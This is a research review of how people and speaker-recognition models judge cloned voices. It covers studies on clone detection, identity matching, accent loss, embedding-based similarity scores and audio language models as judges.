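The mean is least useful when a dispute is about whether *some* people hear a resemblance. If 25 of 100 listeners rate a synthetic voice 5 and the other 75 rate it 1, the mean is 2. On the *ParsVoice* scale that is "Somewhat different, low similarity", even though a quarter of the listeners called the voice identical to the target's. Researchers could show this split by publishing the full spread of ratings with the mean. They could also have each listener rate some pairs twice to check whether the same 25 people hear the resemblance again.

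## How listeners judge cloned voices

Most of the listening tests described so far used recordings of real human speech. Using listeners as ground truth assumes that these results also hold for synthetic voices, an assumption that is probably hardest to justify for voice clones.

In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), a magician made the audio for $150 using ElevenLabs, a service that clones voices for as little as $5 a month. Before such services existed, anyone who recognised a president's voice on the phone had good reason to think the president had spoken, because hardly anyone except a skilled impressionist could have faked it.

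### What a resemblance is worth

A listener's judgment that two recordings are of the same person is weaker evidence of identity when one of them could be a clone. When Tang and Groh played two different recordings of one person, 69% of listeners on average answered "same". The figure was 59% when the second recording was a clone of the first speaker, and 26% when it came from another person of the same sex, age bracket and regional or ethnic accent. A "same" answer is therefore 2.7 times as likely for the real speaker as for one of those other people (a likelihood ratio of 0.69 ÷ 0.26), but only 1.2 times as likely for the real speaker as for a clone (0.69 ÷ 0.59). The share of "same" answers for individual clones ranged from 0% to 100%, and if a clone convinces every listener, a "same" answer is no evidence that the person spoke.

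A recording's resemblance to a person is still evidence that the voice is not an unrelated speaker's. The main remaining possibilities are the person and a clone of their voice, and distinguishing between them requires other evidence, such as phone records or the history of the audio file.

### Detection, identity matching and similarity

Researchers ask listeners different questions about cloned voices, and the answers are easy to confuse. Listeners can decide whether a voice is synthetic (detection), decide whether it belongs to the same speaker as a reference recording (identity matching), or rate how similar the two sound. They do the last two tasks with natural voices as well. Listeners may recognise the target speaker in an obviously robotic clip, or find that a clip sounds entirely human but nothing like the target.

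Detection has a definite right answer, which depends on how the audio was made. In identity matching, whether a clone counts as the same speaker is debatable, so it's usually clearer to report how often listeners answer "same" than how often they are "correct".

### Matching clones to their sources

Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs and had 304 people judge whether pairs of clips came from the same person. They did not tell the listeners that some voices might be synthetic. For pairs of different speakers, they used speaker embeddings to find people who sounded alike. The table compares their results with those of Tang and Groh, who used 100 public figures and a newer cloning system, Cartesia Sonic 3.

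| Pair of clips | "Same" answers, median listener, Barrington and colleagues | "Same" answers, average over pairs, Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings, one speaker | 100% | 69% |
| Real recording and a clone of that speaker | 83.3% | 59% |
| Two real recordings, two speakers | 11.1% | 26% |
| Real recording and a clone of someone else | 3.6% | 27% |
| Two clones of one speaker | 100% | not tested |
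| Clones of two speakers | 0% | not tested |

In both experiments, listeners accepted most clones but accepted real recordings more often. Using a statistical model, Barrington and colleagues estimated that the odds of a "same" answer were about 37% as high for a real recording paired with a clone as for two real recordings. Of their listeners, 27% accepted every clone they heard, while 59% accepted every real pair.

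The large difference between the two columns probably has more to do with the real recordings than with the clones. Barrington and colleagues' speakers answered a series of prompts through one web application, so each speaker's clips were probably recorded with much the same microphone and room. Tang and Groh's clips came from separate interviews and podcasts. When Tang and Groh used two segments of a single recording, listeners answered "same" 91% of the time, much closer to the other study's result.

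How much worse clones appear to do than real recordings depends on which recording they are compared with. Tang and Groh's clones did 32 percentage points worse than another segment of the same recording but only 10 points worse than a different recording of the same person. The 10-point gap seems a fairer estimate, because the researchers made each clone from that different recording, so both started from the same version of the voice.

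The averages also give a rough idea of how much of a speaker's identity cloning preserves. By the earlier formula, listeners' sensitivity (d′) was about 1.1 when the second clip was real and 0.8 when it was a clone. Listeners wrongly answered "same" no more often for clones than for real recordings, so almost all of the drop came from their rejecting clones of the right person.

Acceptance also changes gradually, with no obvious threshold where one person's voice becomes another's. In Tang and Groh's blends of two cloned voices, listeners answered "same" 24% of the time on average when the reference speaker's voice made up a tenth of the mixture or less, 37% when it made up about half, and 50% when it made up more than nine tenths.

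### Telling clones from real speech

In a separate test, Barrington and colleagues played single clips to 300 other people and asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. About one in five listeners did no better than chance on the clones. Because different people took the two tests, the results can't show whether a listener who accepted a clone as the same person would also have believed it was real.

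British listeners did even worse in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). Fifty people heard 40 human voices and an ElevenLabs clone of each, with each voice reading one sentence. They judged 62% of the human voices to be human, and 58% of the clones. Their average sensitivity (d′) was 0.10, not reliably different from guessing.

The two teams prepared their recordings differently, which may explain part of the gap. Lavan and colleagues removed background noise, breaths and similar sounds from all the clips, real and cloned. Barrington and colleagues left them in, and their listeners often reported using breathing and background noise as clues. The six recordings that everyone classified correctly were all real, with audible background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um". But background noise made no significant difference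 overall, so these clues may have misled listeners about as often as they helped.

Spontaneous speech also seems easier to judge. In a small follow-up with 30 people, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones, and 83% for clips in which the speaker read out a question and then answered it. The unscripted clips tended to be longer, so it isn't clear whether spontaneity or length made them easier to judge.

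Listeners' answers also depend on what else they hear. In another experiment, Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 human recordings alongside AI voices that did not imitate anyone in particular. These generic voices were easier to detect than the clones, and listeners called 81% of the human recordings human, up from 62%. A third group heard all three kinds of voice together and judged 72% of the human voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic AI voices to be human. A panel that hears a disputed clip among crude fakes will therefore be more inclined to judge it real.

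Brief training may not help listeners much. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make their answers more accurate. Both detection studies used clones that are at least a year and a half old, and newer ones are probably harder to detect.

### Pitch, accent and sex in similarity ratings

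*Finding the Human Voice in AI* (Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues, 2025) compared three cloning systems using MUSHRA, in which listeners score several clips side by side. Twenty-eight British listeners rated naturalness, and another 27 rated similarity to a reference recording. The similarity scale ran from "definitely a different speaker" to "definitely the same speaker", so it measured confidence about identity rather than similarity.

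ElevenLabs was the only system whose clones did not score significantly below real speech on either scale. The open-source systems StyleTTS-2 and XTTS-v2 scored lower on both. With only 27 listeners, the lack of a significant difference in similarity (p = 0.097) is weak evidence that the ElevenLabs clones were as good as real recordings. The researchers excluded 9 of the original 36 listeners, mainly because they did not reliably give 0 to a clip of a different speaker, but some of them may have heard a resemblance between the voices.

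Bakkouche and colleagues also reduced the pitch range of real recordings to 30% of the original, leaving timing and loudness unchanged. These flattened recordings received significantly lower similarity scores than the originals, and their scores were not reliably different from those of the two weaker cloning systems. Listeners therefore doubted that a speaker was herself when her delivery was monotonous, much as listeners in the sorting experiments who did not know the speaker mistook one expressive person for several. Flat pitch could also have lowered the weaker clones' scores, but the researchers did not measure the clones' pitch and make no causal claim.

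The two British speakers scored higher than the American one for real speech, flattened speech and ElevenLabs clones, but lower for StyleTTS-2 and XTTS-v2. The researchers suggest that the listeners knew British accents better and that the open-source systems had less British speech in their training data. That is plausible, but there was only one American speaker, and even her real recordings scored lower, so something about her voice or recordings could be responsible.

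The evidence on sex is even weaker. The British man scored significantly higher than the British woman for similarity only when the researchers had flattened the pitch, and each group again had only one speaker. In Barrington and colleagues' much larger sample, the odds of a "same" answer were about 1.5 times as high for men's voices as for women's. But that figure combines real pairs with clone pairs, so it doesn't show that cloning works better for men.

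### Cloning as style transfer

The speakers in Lavan and colleagues' experiments mostly had standard British or American accents. In *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied people whose accents a cloning system might be more likely to change. They recorded 86 non-native speakers of English, from 22 language backgrounds, reading a standard nine-sentence passage, and cloned their voices with ElevenLabs V3, Coqui-XTTS and Chatterbox. They gave each system one sentence as a reference and had it generate the next, so that it couldn't copy how the speaker had read the sentence it was generating.

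On their project page, Zhou and colleagues describe their results as 4,000 paired annotations from 177 listeners, all Americans whose only language was English. In each session, one listener rated ten real clips and their ten clones on five-point scales, without knowing which were which. The clips were played in random order, not side by side in pairs.

Listeners rated the clones significantly higher than the real clips on every scale. They thought the clones sounded warmer (an average of 2.8, compared with 2.4), more authoritative, more like a native speaker, more like a customer-service agent and even more humanlike. Using a longer reference clip of about 37 seconds did not remove these differences, and neither did setting ElevenLabs to its least expressive mode. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these systems apply a style to a voice instead of copying it faithfully.

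Listeners' ratings and an automatic accent classifier both indicated that the clones had lost much of their foreign accent. The classifier assigned every Coqui-XTTS clone to American, British, Canadian, Australian or New Zealand English. Chatterbox and ElevenLabs each moved 78% of the non-native speakers into one of those groups. The exact percentages depend on the classifier, which has only 16 accents to choose from.

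The listeners also said they would be more likely to trust instructions or answers from the clones and more comfortable having an intimate conversation with them. These answers are predictions, since nobody in the experiment had to act on a voice's advice. The loss of accent may also account for much of the effect. Lavan and colleagues cloned speakers who mostly had little foreign accent. Listeners did not rate those clones significantly more trustworthy than the real voices (58.9 against 57.1 out of 100), though they did find them more dominant. The clones did not sound more human than the real voices either. Zhou and colleagues themselves suspect that listeners' idea of a humanlike voice favours fluent, standard English.

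Nobody asked the listeners whether a clone and its source were the same person, and this is the main gap in the argument. A voice can become warmer and still be recognisable, as happens when somebody answers the phone at work. The ratings show that cloning changes the impression a voice makes, but not how often it makes the speaker unrecognisable. Even a change in impression matters a great deal to someone who wants to keep their own voice after an illness.

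### Whether clones sound more like each other

Zhou and colleagues tested distinctiveness by training a classifier to recognise 43 speakers from simple acoustic measurements. They trained it on five sentences from each speaker and tested it on the remaining four. It identified 85% of the real clips correctly, while a classifier trained and tested on clones identified only 53%. The clone classifier also mistook women for men more often, in 17.2% of cases compared with 7.4% for real speech.

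This drop may overstate how much the voices themselves converged. Each speaker recorded the real clips in one sitting, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the sound of a microphone or room, which the cloning systems then removed. Zhou and colleagues checked the quality of the clips by hand and think such artefacts are unlikely to explain their results, but that check would not remove every trace of a recording setup. Each cloned sentence also came from a different short reference clip, which could have made one person's clones less consistent with each other.

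The researchers also used Chatterbox to make clones of clones for 50 rounds. The voices drifted in a common direction, with rising pitch, and the male and female speakers ended up in one cluster. Random errors should have scattered the voices around their starting points, so the drift is good evidence that Chatterbox pulls voices towards a particular style.

Evidence from listeners is mixed. In *Inconsistent prosodies more severely impair speaker discrimination of Artificial-Intelligence-cloned than human talkers*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) played pairs of clips to 36 Mandarin speakers, who judged whether both clips had the same speaker. The clips came from 24 people paired by sex and similar height. When the speakers were different, the odds of a correct answer were less than half as high for clones as for human recordings. When the speaker was the same, listeners did about equally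 well with clones and human recordings. However, the broader statistical tests for an effect of cloning were not significant, so the result rests on follow-up comparisons.

Barrington and colleagues' results conflict with this, since their median listener never mistook clones of two people for one person. The languages, cloning systems and choice of pairs all differed, and any of these could explain the conflict. When their listeners heard two clones of one speaker, at least three quarters of them answered "same" every time, compared with 59% for real recordings. This suggests that clones of one person vary less than the person's own voice does, which could make two clones easy to match even if neither is a good copy.

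### Accented Mandarin

Zhou and colleagues measured accent but not perceived identity. In *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented Chinese speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) focused mainly on perceived identity. They cloned standard and heavily accented Mandarin speakers with ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice, then compared each clone with its original using speaker embeddings and ratings from 67 native listeners.

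For the embeddings, they calculated how much farther a clone was from the original recordings than those recordings were from each other:

clone divergence = average original-to-clone distance − average original-to-original distance

The divergence was about 0.21 for ElevenLabs and below 0.02 for MiniMax and AnyVoice. By this measure, MiniMax and AnyVoice clones were about as close to the speaker as the speaker's own recordings. The divergence was almost the same for accented and standard speakers.

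Listeners rated clones of accented speakers as less similar to their originals than clones of standard speakers were to theirs, a difference the embeddings did not clearly show. The odds of a higher rating were about 3.7 times as high for standard speakers with AnyVoice and 3.4 times as high with MiniMax. ElevenLabs showed no reliable difference, perhaps because its clones got lower ratings for both groups. ElevenLabs did best with the British listeners, so a good result in one language may not carry over to another.

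The listeners also found the clones easier to understand than the originals, and the gain was larger for accented speech. Yang and colleagues suggest that cloning moves an accented voice towards the standard, which makes it clearer but less like the speaker. This fits well with Zhou and colleagues' finding that clones lose their accents. But nobody rated the accents of the Mandarin clones, so their shift towards the standard is still an inference.

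The disagreement between the embeddings and the listeners is also less certain than it looks. Original-to-clone distances were somewhat larger for accented speakers with all three systems, but these estimates were too imprecise to rely on. A larger sample might have shown the same pattern in both measures. The accented and standard recordings also came from different collections, so differences in the recordings could have affected the ratings.

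### Acceptance by strangers

Recruited listeners usually don't know the speaker, so passing a typical test shows only that strangers accept the clone. That is enough for some purposes. For example, a bank clerk who compares a caller with an old recording doesn't know the customer either, so a clone that fools strangers is a threat to the bank.

Strangers' judgments have a serious weakness as a general standard of success. If a clone drops an accent or a habit of phrasing, a stranger may attribute the change to a different mood or occasion. Zhou and colleagues' listeners even preferred the altered voices in several respects. A system could therefore satisfy strangers with a pleasant, clear voice of roughly the right pitch and timbre, yet fail to convince the speaker's family.

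Rejection by strangers is no better as proof of failure, since strangers often reject real recordings of the same person too.

### Listeners who know the speaker

Familiarity helps people recognise natural voices, but its effect on how they judge clones is harder to predict. People who know a speaker may notice what the clone gets wrong, or they may be more forgiving because they are used to hearing the voice vary. Lavan and colleagues think a clone that convinces strangers may not convince people who know the speaker well, but they tested only strangers.

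They also describe earlier work in which strangers rated clones higher than real recordings for warmth and competence. When listeners knew the voice, or when it was their own, their opinion of the clone depended on how close it sounded to the original. These listeners seem to judge a clone by comparing it with the voice they know, which strangers cannot do.

*Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with listeners who knew the cloned speakers. In one, 17 students heard an animated character speak with a clone of their lecturer's voice. In the other, 65 followers of two online content creators heard a character speak with a cloned voice of the creator they knew better. The researchers accepted only followers who could give that creator's real name and stage name and had watched or listened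 to the creator in the previous three months. Everyone also heard the same character speak with a clone of an unfamiliar voice.

The researchers found little evidence that a familiar voice made the character seem to have the speaker's personality. When the character had the lecturer's voice, students rated its likability and agreeableness closer to the lecturer's. Among the followers, only extraversion ratings moved closer to the speaker's. Any of these effects could be due to chance, because the researchers tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests. A familiar voice also did not significantly affect trust.

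In their written comments, the followers mentioned recognition of the voice 17 times, and they often acknowledged the likeness while pointing out where the clone differed from the original. Only one comment called the familiar clone natural or pleasant, compared with five for the unfamiliar one. The followers had just rated the creator from memory, which probably made the voice easier to recognise.

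These comments fit the idea that familiar listeners are harder to satisfy, but they don't establish it. Nobody asked the followers to decide whether the creator had really spoken, and strangers might have noticed the same flaws. The creators' clones were made with XTTS-v2. Bakkouche and colleagues' listeners presumably didn't know the speakers, and they also rated that system's output well below real speech. The followers might have found fewer flaws in clones from a better system.

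Tang and Groh's public data could support a more direct comparison. In each trial, they also asked listeners who the first speaker was, offering four names and "I don't know". Listeners picked the right name in about 22% of trials, so a researcher could compare how often listeners who did and did not name the speaker correctly accepted the same clones. Some of the correct answers will have been guesses, though, and recognising a celebrity's voice is different from knowing a parent's.

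## Whether speaker-recognition scores can replace listeners

Voice-cloning researchers can rarely afford to ask listeners about every clip. They usually run the clone and a real recording of the speaker through a speaker-recognition model and report the cosine similarity of the two embeddings as a measure of how alike the voices sound. Researchers also tend to choose the model with the lowest equal error rate (EER), assuming it will best reflect what people hear, according to *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

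### The argument and its gap

The reasoning behind this practice goes roughly as follows:

1. Speaker-recognition models identify speakers better than people do.
2. They therefore represent voices better.
3. The cosine similarity of their embeddings therefore measures how alike two voices sound.

Tests on phone calls and celebrity interviews mostly support the claim about identification, with a possible exception for very short clips. These models also represent voices better, if "better" means keeping the information that separates speakers. But their scores don't necessarily measure resemblance. To identify speakers, a model only has to score two recordings of one person higher than recordings of two different people. Its EER doesn't depend on how it ranks pairs of different people against each other.

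A model can tell speakers apart without error and still not match listeners' judgements of which voices sound alike. For example, if Anna and Beth sound almost the same and Carla sounds like neither of them, one model might score every same-speaker pair 0.9, Anna and Beth 0.3, and Anna and Carla 0.1. Another might give the same-speaker pairs the same score, but Anna and Beth 0.1 and Anna and Carla 0.3. Both have an EER of 0%, because a cutoff of 0.5 separates the same-speaker pairs from the rest, but only the first model's scores match what listeners hear. Training could even make the match worse, since it penalises a model for scoring Anna and Beth as highly similar.

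### Error rates and agreement with listeners

Chen and colleagues tested whether this gap matters in practice. They trained their own models so they could change only the training objective, the formula for the errors a model learns to reduce.

The comparison covered seven training objectives. Three are classification objectives, which train a model to assign each recording to one of 5,994 speakers. Two of these, AM-Softmax and AAM-Softmax, also require the correct speaker's score to exceed the others by a margin. The other four are metric-learning objectives, which compare recordings with each other. In the two "prototypical" versions, for example, a recording has to be closer to the average of its speaker's other recordings than to any other speaker's average.

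The researchers used each objective in five model conditions. Three were neural networks: ECAPA-TDNN, Fast ResNet-34 and ReDimNet-B2. The other two used WavLM, a general-purpose speech model, unchanged in one condition and trained further in the other. The researchers trained each of the 35 combinations three times.

They measured EER on a standard VoxCeleb test. For perceived similarity, they used VoxSim, in which listeners rated pairs of VoxCeleb clips from 1 to 6. They measured a model's alignment with listeners as the Spearman correlation between its cosine similarities and the average ratings. This is 1 if the model and the listeners rank the pairs in the same order, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

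The correlation between EER and alignment was +0.07 across the 35 combinations (p = 0.71). It would have been strongly negative if better verification meant better alignment. Within single model conditions, the correlation ranged from −0.68 to +0.61 and was never statistically significant, although with only seven objectives per condition, these tests could detect only a strong relationship.

The training objective made much more difference. Alignment ranged from 0.395 to 0.499 for the prototypical objectives and from 0.080 to 0.298 for the classification ones. ECAPA-TDNN had an EER of 1.47% with both the AAM-Softmax and Angular Prototypical objectives, but its alignment was 0.111 with AAM-Softmax and 0.406 with Angular Prototypical. The researchers also tested four publicly available models, which had low EERs but poor alignment, so the problem affects models that people use.

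All 35 combinations were good at verification, with average EERs between 1.1% and 5.6%, so the result shows only that EER is a poor way to choose among good models. EER may still be useful when some models are much worse. Tang and Groh compared eleven models with EERs from 1.5% to 37.5% on real recordings, and the models that separated speakers better generally also predicted listeners' answers better, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

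### Why same-speaker pairs distort the comparison

Tang and Groh's correlation of 0.84 includes same-speaker pairs, while Chen and colleagues used only the 16,905 different-speaker pairs in VoxSim, leaving out 10,792 same-speaker pairs. Listeners usually rate two recordings of one person as more alike than recordings of two people, so a model's scores can correlate fairly well with their ratings just by separating same-speaker pairs from different-speaker ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by scoring every same-speaker pair 1 and every different-speaker pair 0. Across all pairs, these scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the ratings, even though they don't show which different speakers sound more alike.

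Tang and Groh's results show the same effect. Across all pairs, the six models trained on speaker labels correlated with listeners' answers at 0.60 to 0.66, while four self-supervised models, which learn from speech without speaker labels, reached only 0.46 to 0.51. On pairs of different speakers, four of the six speaker-trained models did no better than the self-supervised ones, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.39 for both groups. ECAPA-TDNN fell from second to tenth among the eleven models.

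Resemblyzer (0.54) and x-vector (0.48) still stood out, and they had the highest EERs of the six models, at 12% and 11%. This fits Chen and colleagues' findings quite well. The training objective was metric learning for resemblyzer, classification without a margin for x-vector, and classification with a margin for the other four. But the six models also differ in design and training data, so the objective may not be the only reason these two stood out.

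Leaving out same-speaker pairs is a limitation because someone who compares a clone with its source mostly wants to know about very similar voices. Tang and Groh's clones provide some evidence about such voices. They fitted a line that predicted listeners' answers from cosine similarity on real recordings, then applied it to clones and blends. For all eleven models, listeners answered "same" less often for high-scoring synthetic pairs than the line predicted. A score that would usually mean "same person" for two real recordings therefore overestimates how often listeners will judge a clone and its source to be the same person. Most of the clones came from one commercial system, so the error could be larger or smaller for others.

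### Effective dimensionality

Chen and colleagues then looked for a property of the embeddings that would explain the differences in alignment, and chose effective dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which a model spreads out its speakers. An embedding may contain 192 numbers and still spread speakers mostly along a few directions.

To calculate it, they averaged each speaker's embeddings into a single point, which gave 1,251 points. They then used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions in which the points vary, and measured the variance λ along each one. The effective dimensionality is:

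d_eff = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_K)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_K²)

K is the length of the embedding. Take two embeddings of length 4, both with a total variance of 4:

- **Evenly spread speakers:** the variances are 1, 1, 1 and 1, so d_eff = 4² ÷ (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 4.
- **Speakers mostly along one line:** the variances are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so d_eff = 4² ÷ (13.69 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 1.17.

Across the 35 combinations, the correlation between effective dimensionality and alignment was −0.95, so models that used fewer directions agreed better with listeners. Within the five individual model conditions, the correlation ranged from −0.71 to −1.00 and was statistically significant in four. ECAPA-TDNN had an effective dimensionality of 98 and an alignment of 0.080 when trained with AM-Softmax, compared with 27 and 0.395 when trained with the Prototypical objective.

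A likely explanation is that listeners rely on a few broad qualities of a voice. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few dimensions captured people's judgements of voice similarity. A model that gives equal weight to dozens of subtler differences may separate speakers very well but will rank pairs of voices differently from a listener. Geometry may also contribute. If speakers are evenly spread over *d* directions, the cosine similarity of two random speakers typically differs from 0 by about 1/√*d*, which is 0.19 for 27 directions and 0.10 for 98. So with more directions, nearly all pairs of strangers get similar scores.

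The correlation of −0.95 is less conclusive than it looks because the 35 combinations are seven objectives, each repeated in five conditions. The objectives could affect alignment in some other way while also changing effective dimensionality.

### Narrowing the embedding

To test this, the researchers retrained ECAPA-TDNN with four of the objectives and embeddings of different lengths. Increasing the length from 192 to 512 changed almost nothing, because the model didn't use the extra directions. Shortening it had a large effect, shown here for two of the objectives.

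| Length of embedding | AM-Softmax: EER | AM-Softmax: alignment | AM-Softmax: d_eff | Angular Prototypical: EER | Angular Prototypical: alignment | Angular Prototypical: d_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 1.62% | 0.080 | 98.3 | 1.47% | 0.406 | 33.0 |
| 32 | 2.74% | 0.252 | 23.9 | 2.15% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 6.63% | 0.501 | 5.4 | 5.49% | 0.529 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 20.48% | 0.738 | 1.5 | 13.60% | 0.666 | 2.1 |

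With only three numbers per voice, AM-Softmax went from the worst alignment in the study to the best, while its equal error rate (EER) rose from under 2% to about 20%. Training also became unstable with so few numbers, and AAM-Softmax failed in two of three runs.

This is much better evidence that dimensionality matters, at least for ECAPA-TDNN. Chen and colleagues point out that an EER of 20% is also within the range reported for people on VoxCeleb clips. A similar error rate doesn't make the model human-like, since it could confuse different pairs than people do.

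It's unclear what the three-number model measures. Its effective dimensionality of 1.5 means it arranges the speakers almost along a line. If some of the different-speaker pairs consist of a man and a woman, a model could get a high alignment largely by putting men at one end and women at the other. Results for same-sex pairs alone would show whether this one did, but Chen and colleagues don't report them. Tang and Groh matched the speakers in their different-speaker pairs for sex, age bracket and accent, and no model's correlation with listeners exceeded 0.54 on those pairs.

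Developers can get better similarity scores without accepting a 20% error rate, though. Changing ECAPA-TDNN's training objective raised its alignment from about 0.1 to about 0.4 without increasing its EER. Developers could also use separate models to check identity and measure similarity.

### How much two ratings per pair can support

VoxSim has only about two ratings for each pair, from around a dozen listeners. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.4, the earlier formulas give a noise ceiling of about 0.76 for two listeners. An alignment of 0.406 would then be a little over half of that ceiling, and 0.738 would nearly reach it.

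The correlation of 0.738 also suggests that a single rating has a reliability of at least about 0.37. This estimate is approximate because the formulas are for ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations.

The difference between alignments of 0.111 and 0.406 is hard to attribute to random noise, since both models were compared with the same ratings of almost 17,000 pairs. The small number of listeners is a more serious limitation. If most of them paid particular attention to pitch, for example, models that emphasise pitch would score well, and other models might do better with a different group of listeners.

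Tang and Groh had far more listeners, with about 39 judgements for most pairs of real recordings and about 10 for clones and blends, but automatic scores still fell well short of predicting listeners' answers. A perfect model could have explained 70.5% of the variance in those answers. Their best model, resemblyzer, explained 43%, which is 61% of that maximum.

### Other comparisons between models and listeners

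Earlier comparisons gave conflicting results. *Human-like cross-language generalisation in deep neural speaker embeddings and its acoustic foundations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In 2020, Gerlach and colleagues, using an older kind of system, found that automatic scores for English speech correlated positively with the ratings of both English and German listeners, more strongly for the English ones. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested seven neural networks on English speech under closely controlled conditions and found no significant correlation with listeners' judgements. The networks' scores did correlate with a combination of 24 acoustic measurements, so they reflected some properties of the voices, but not the ones listeners were responding to.

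Xu and colleagues' own results are more favourable. They compared 18 speaker-embedding models with the ratings of 40 listeners, using phrases of under two seconds from ten women who spoke Cantonese and English. The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.57. Because 40 of the 220 pairs had a single speaker, some of this agreement probably comes from recognising identity. But both the models and the listeners also gave lower similarity scores to two recordings of the same woman when she spoke Cantonese in one and English in the other.

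Kishi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?*, avoided the problem of identity by using only pairs of different speakers. Each pair was of the same sex, so a model couldn't do well just by separating men from women either. The ratings covered 100 Japanese speakers and 52 English-speaking women. They compared these ratings with 43 speech and audio models, most of them developed for other purposes, such as transcribing or generating speech. They concluded that the models "partially align" with people and that agreement varies greatly between models.

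Some of this variation was systematic. In a regression, the parts of a model that encode incoming speech agreed with listeners much better than the parts that generate output. Larger models agreed slightly less well, and the amount of training data made no clear difference to a model's best correlation. AudioGen, which produces general sound effects, sometimes did better than models trained only on speech. However, many of the 43 models are versions of one another, and eight are components of a single speech synthesiser, so there are fewer than 43 independent cases.

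Kishi and colleagues also found that supervised models did somewhat better than self-supervised ones. This seems to conflict with Tang and Groh's results, where Whisper, a supervised speech-recognition model trained on transcribed audio, came last with a correlation of 0.23. Kishi and colleagues averaged ten recordings per speaker, which evens out differences in what people said and may have helped models that focus on words.

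The score also depends on which of a neural network's successive layers researchers take the embedding from. In both studies, agreement with listeners often fell in the later layers. Tang and Groh's self-supervised models had correlations of 0.46 to 0.51 at their best layers but only 0.03 to 0.27 at their last.

### The case for automatic scores

A good automatic score can agree with the majority of listeners more often than a typical listener does. Tang and Groh found that resemblyzer agreed with the majority on 79% of pairs, while the average listener agreed with the majority of the other listeners on 73%. Resemblyzer did better than 72% of listeners, though it had some advantage because the researchers had used listeners' answers to set its cutoff. Even so, a developer who can afford only one or two listeners might well do better with a good automatic score, but the comparison doesn't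 show that a score can replace a panel of thirty.

Automatic scoring is also fast and repeatable. A developer can score a million clips overnight, and the same two files will get the same score next year. This makes the scores useful for finding clips that have changed or gone badly wrong.

But a score can be repeatable and still be wrong for reasons unrelated to the voice. Carbonneau and colleagues split each speaker's recordings into two groups and checked whether embeddings could tell the groups apart. Since both groups came from the same person, the equal error rate (EER) should have been 50%. When one group had the shorter recordings and the other the longer ones, the EER fell to between 30% and 39%, depending on the model. Adding moderate noise to one group lowered it to between 15% and 38%.

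Although Resemblyzer was the model that agreed best with Tang and Groh's listeners, it was especially sensitive to equalization. A simple filter that changed the balance of high and low frequencies reduced its EER to 7% or less, so it scored filtered and unfiltered recordings of one person almost as if they came from two speakers. Matching the frequency balance of the recordings brought the EER back to 50%. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend doing this before comparing synthetic speech with real speech, as well as using clips of similar length and checking noise levels.

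The remaining argument for these models is that they identify speakers better than people do. That is a good reason to use them for questions of identity, but not a reason to prefer them for measuring perceived similarity, which listeners define.

Even a score that ranks pairs of voices well must be calibrated against listeners' judgments before it can be read as a degree of resemblance. For seven of Tang and Groh's eleven models, the average cosine similarity was far above the share of listeners who answered "same", so a cosine similarity of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of listeners would answer "same".

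### Audio language models as judges

Some developers now use audio language models, which are chatbots that accept sound as well as text, to judge speech. These models can judge overall quality well. *AudioJudge* (2025) compared two models' rankings of spoken assistants with people's preferences and reports correlations between 0.73 and 0.90 when the models were given no examples. But people may prefer an assistant for what it says, so this is weak evidence that the models can judge voices.

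On speaker identity, the models do much worse without special training. In *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on balanced sets of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs. Accuracy ranged from chance to 74%, and depended partly on whether the researchers supplied the two clips separately or joined them. Training one of the models on speaker pairs raised its accuracy on clips longer than six seconds from 74% to 90%, compared with 96% for ECAPA-TDNN. On clips under two seconds, the trained model slightly outperformed ECAPA-TDNN, by 81% to 79%.

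*SpeakerSleuth* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) tested similarity more directly. People and twelve audio language models ranked a real recording and three clones by how closely each matched a reference recording of the speaker. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the same closest match as people 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and reproduced the full ranking 17% of the time, compared with 4%. The human judges ranked a shared set of clips very consistently, so disagreement among them doesn't explain these results.

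Text can also make these models worse at detecting a change of voice. In another of Lee and colleagues' tests, the models received five lines by one speaker from a dialogue and had to judge whether the voice stayed the same. In some dialogues, the researchers had converted one line to a voice of the opposite sex. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 72% of these changes from the audio alone, but only 47% when it also received the other speakers' lines as text. GPT-4o-audio fell from 33% to 6%. Anyone who uses such a model to compare voices should probably withhold the transcript.

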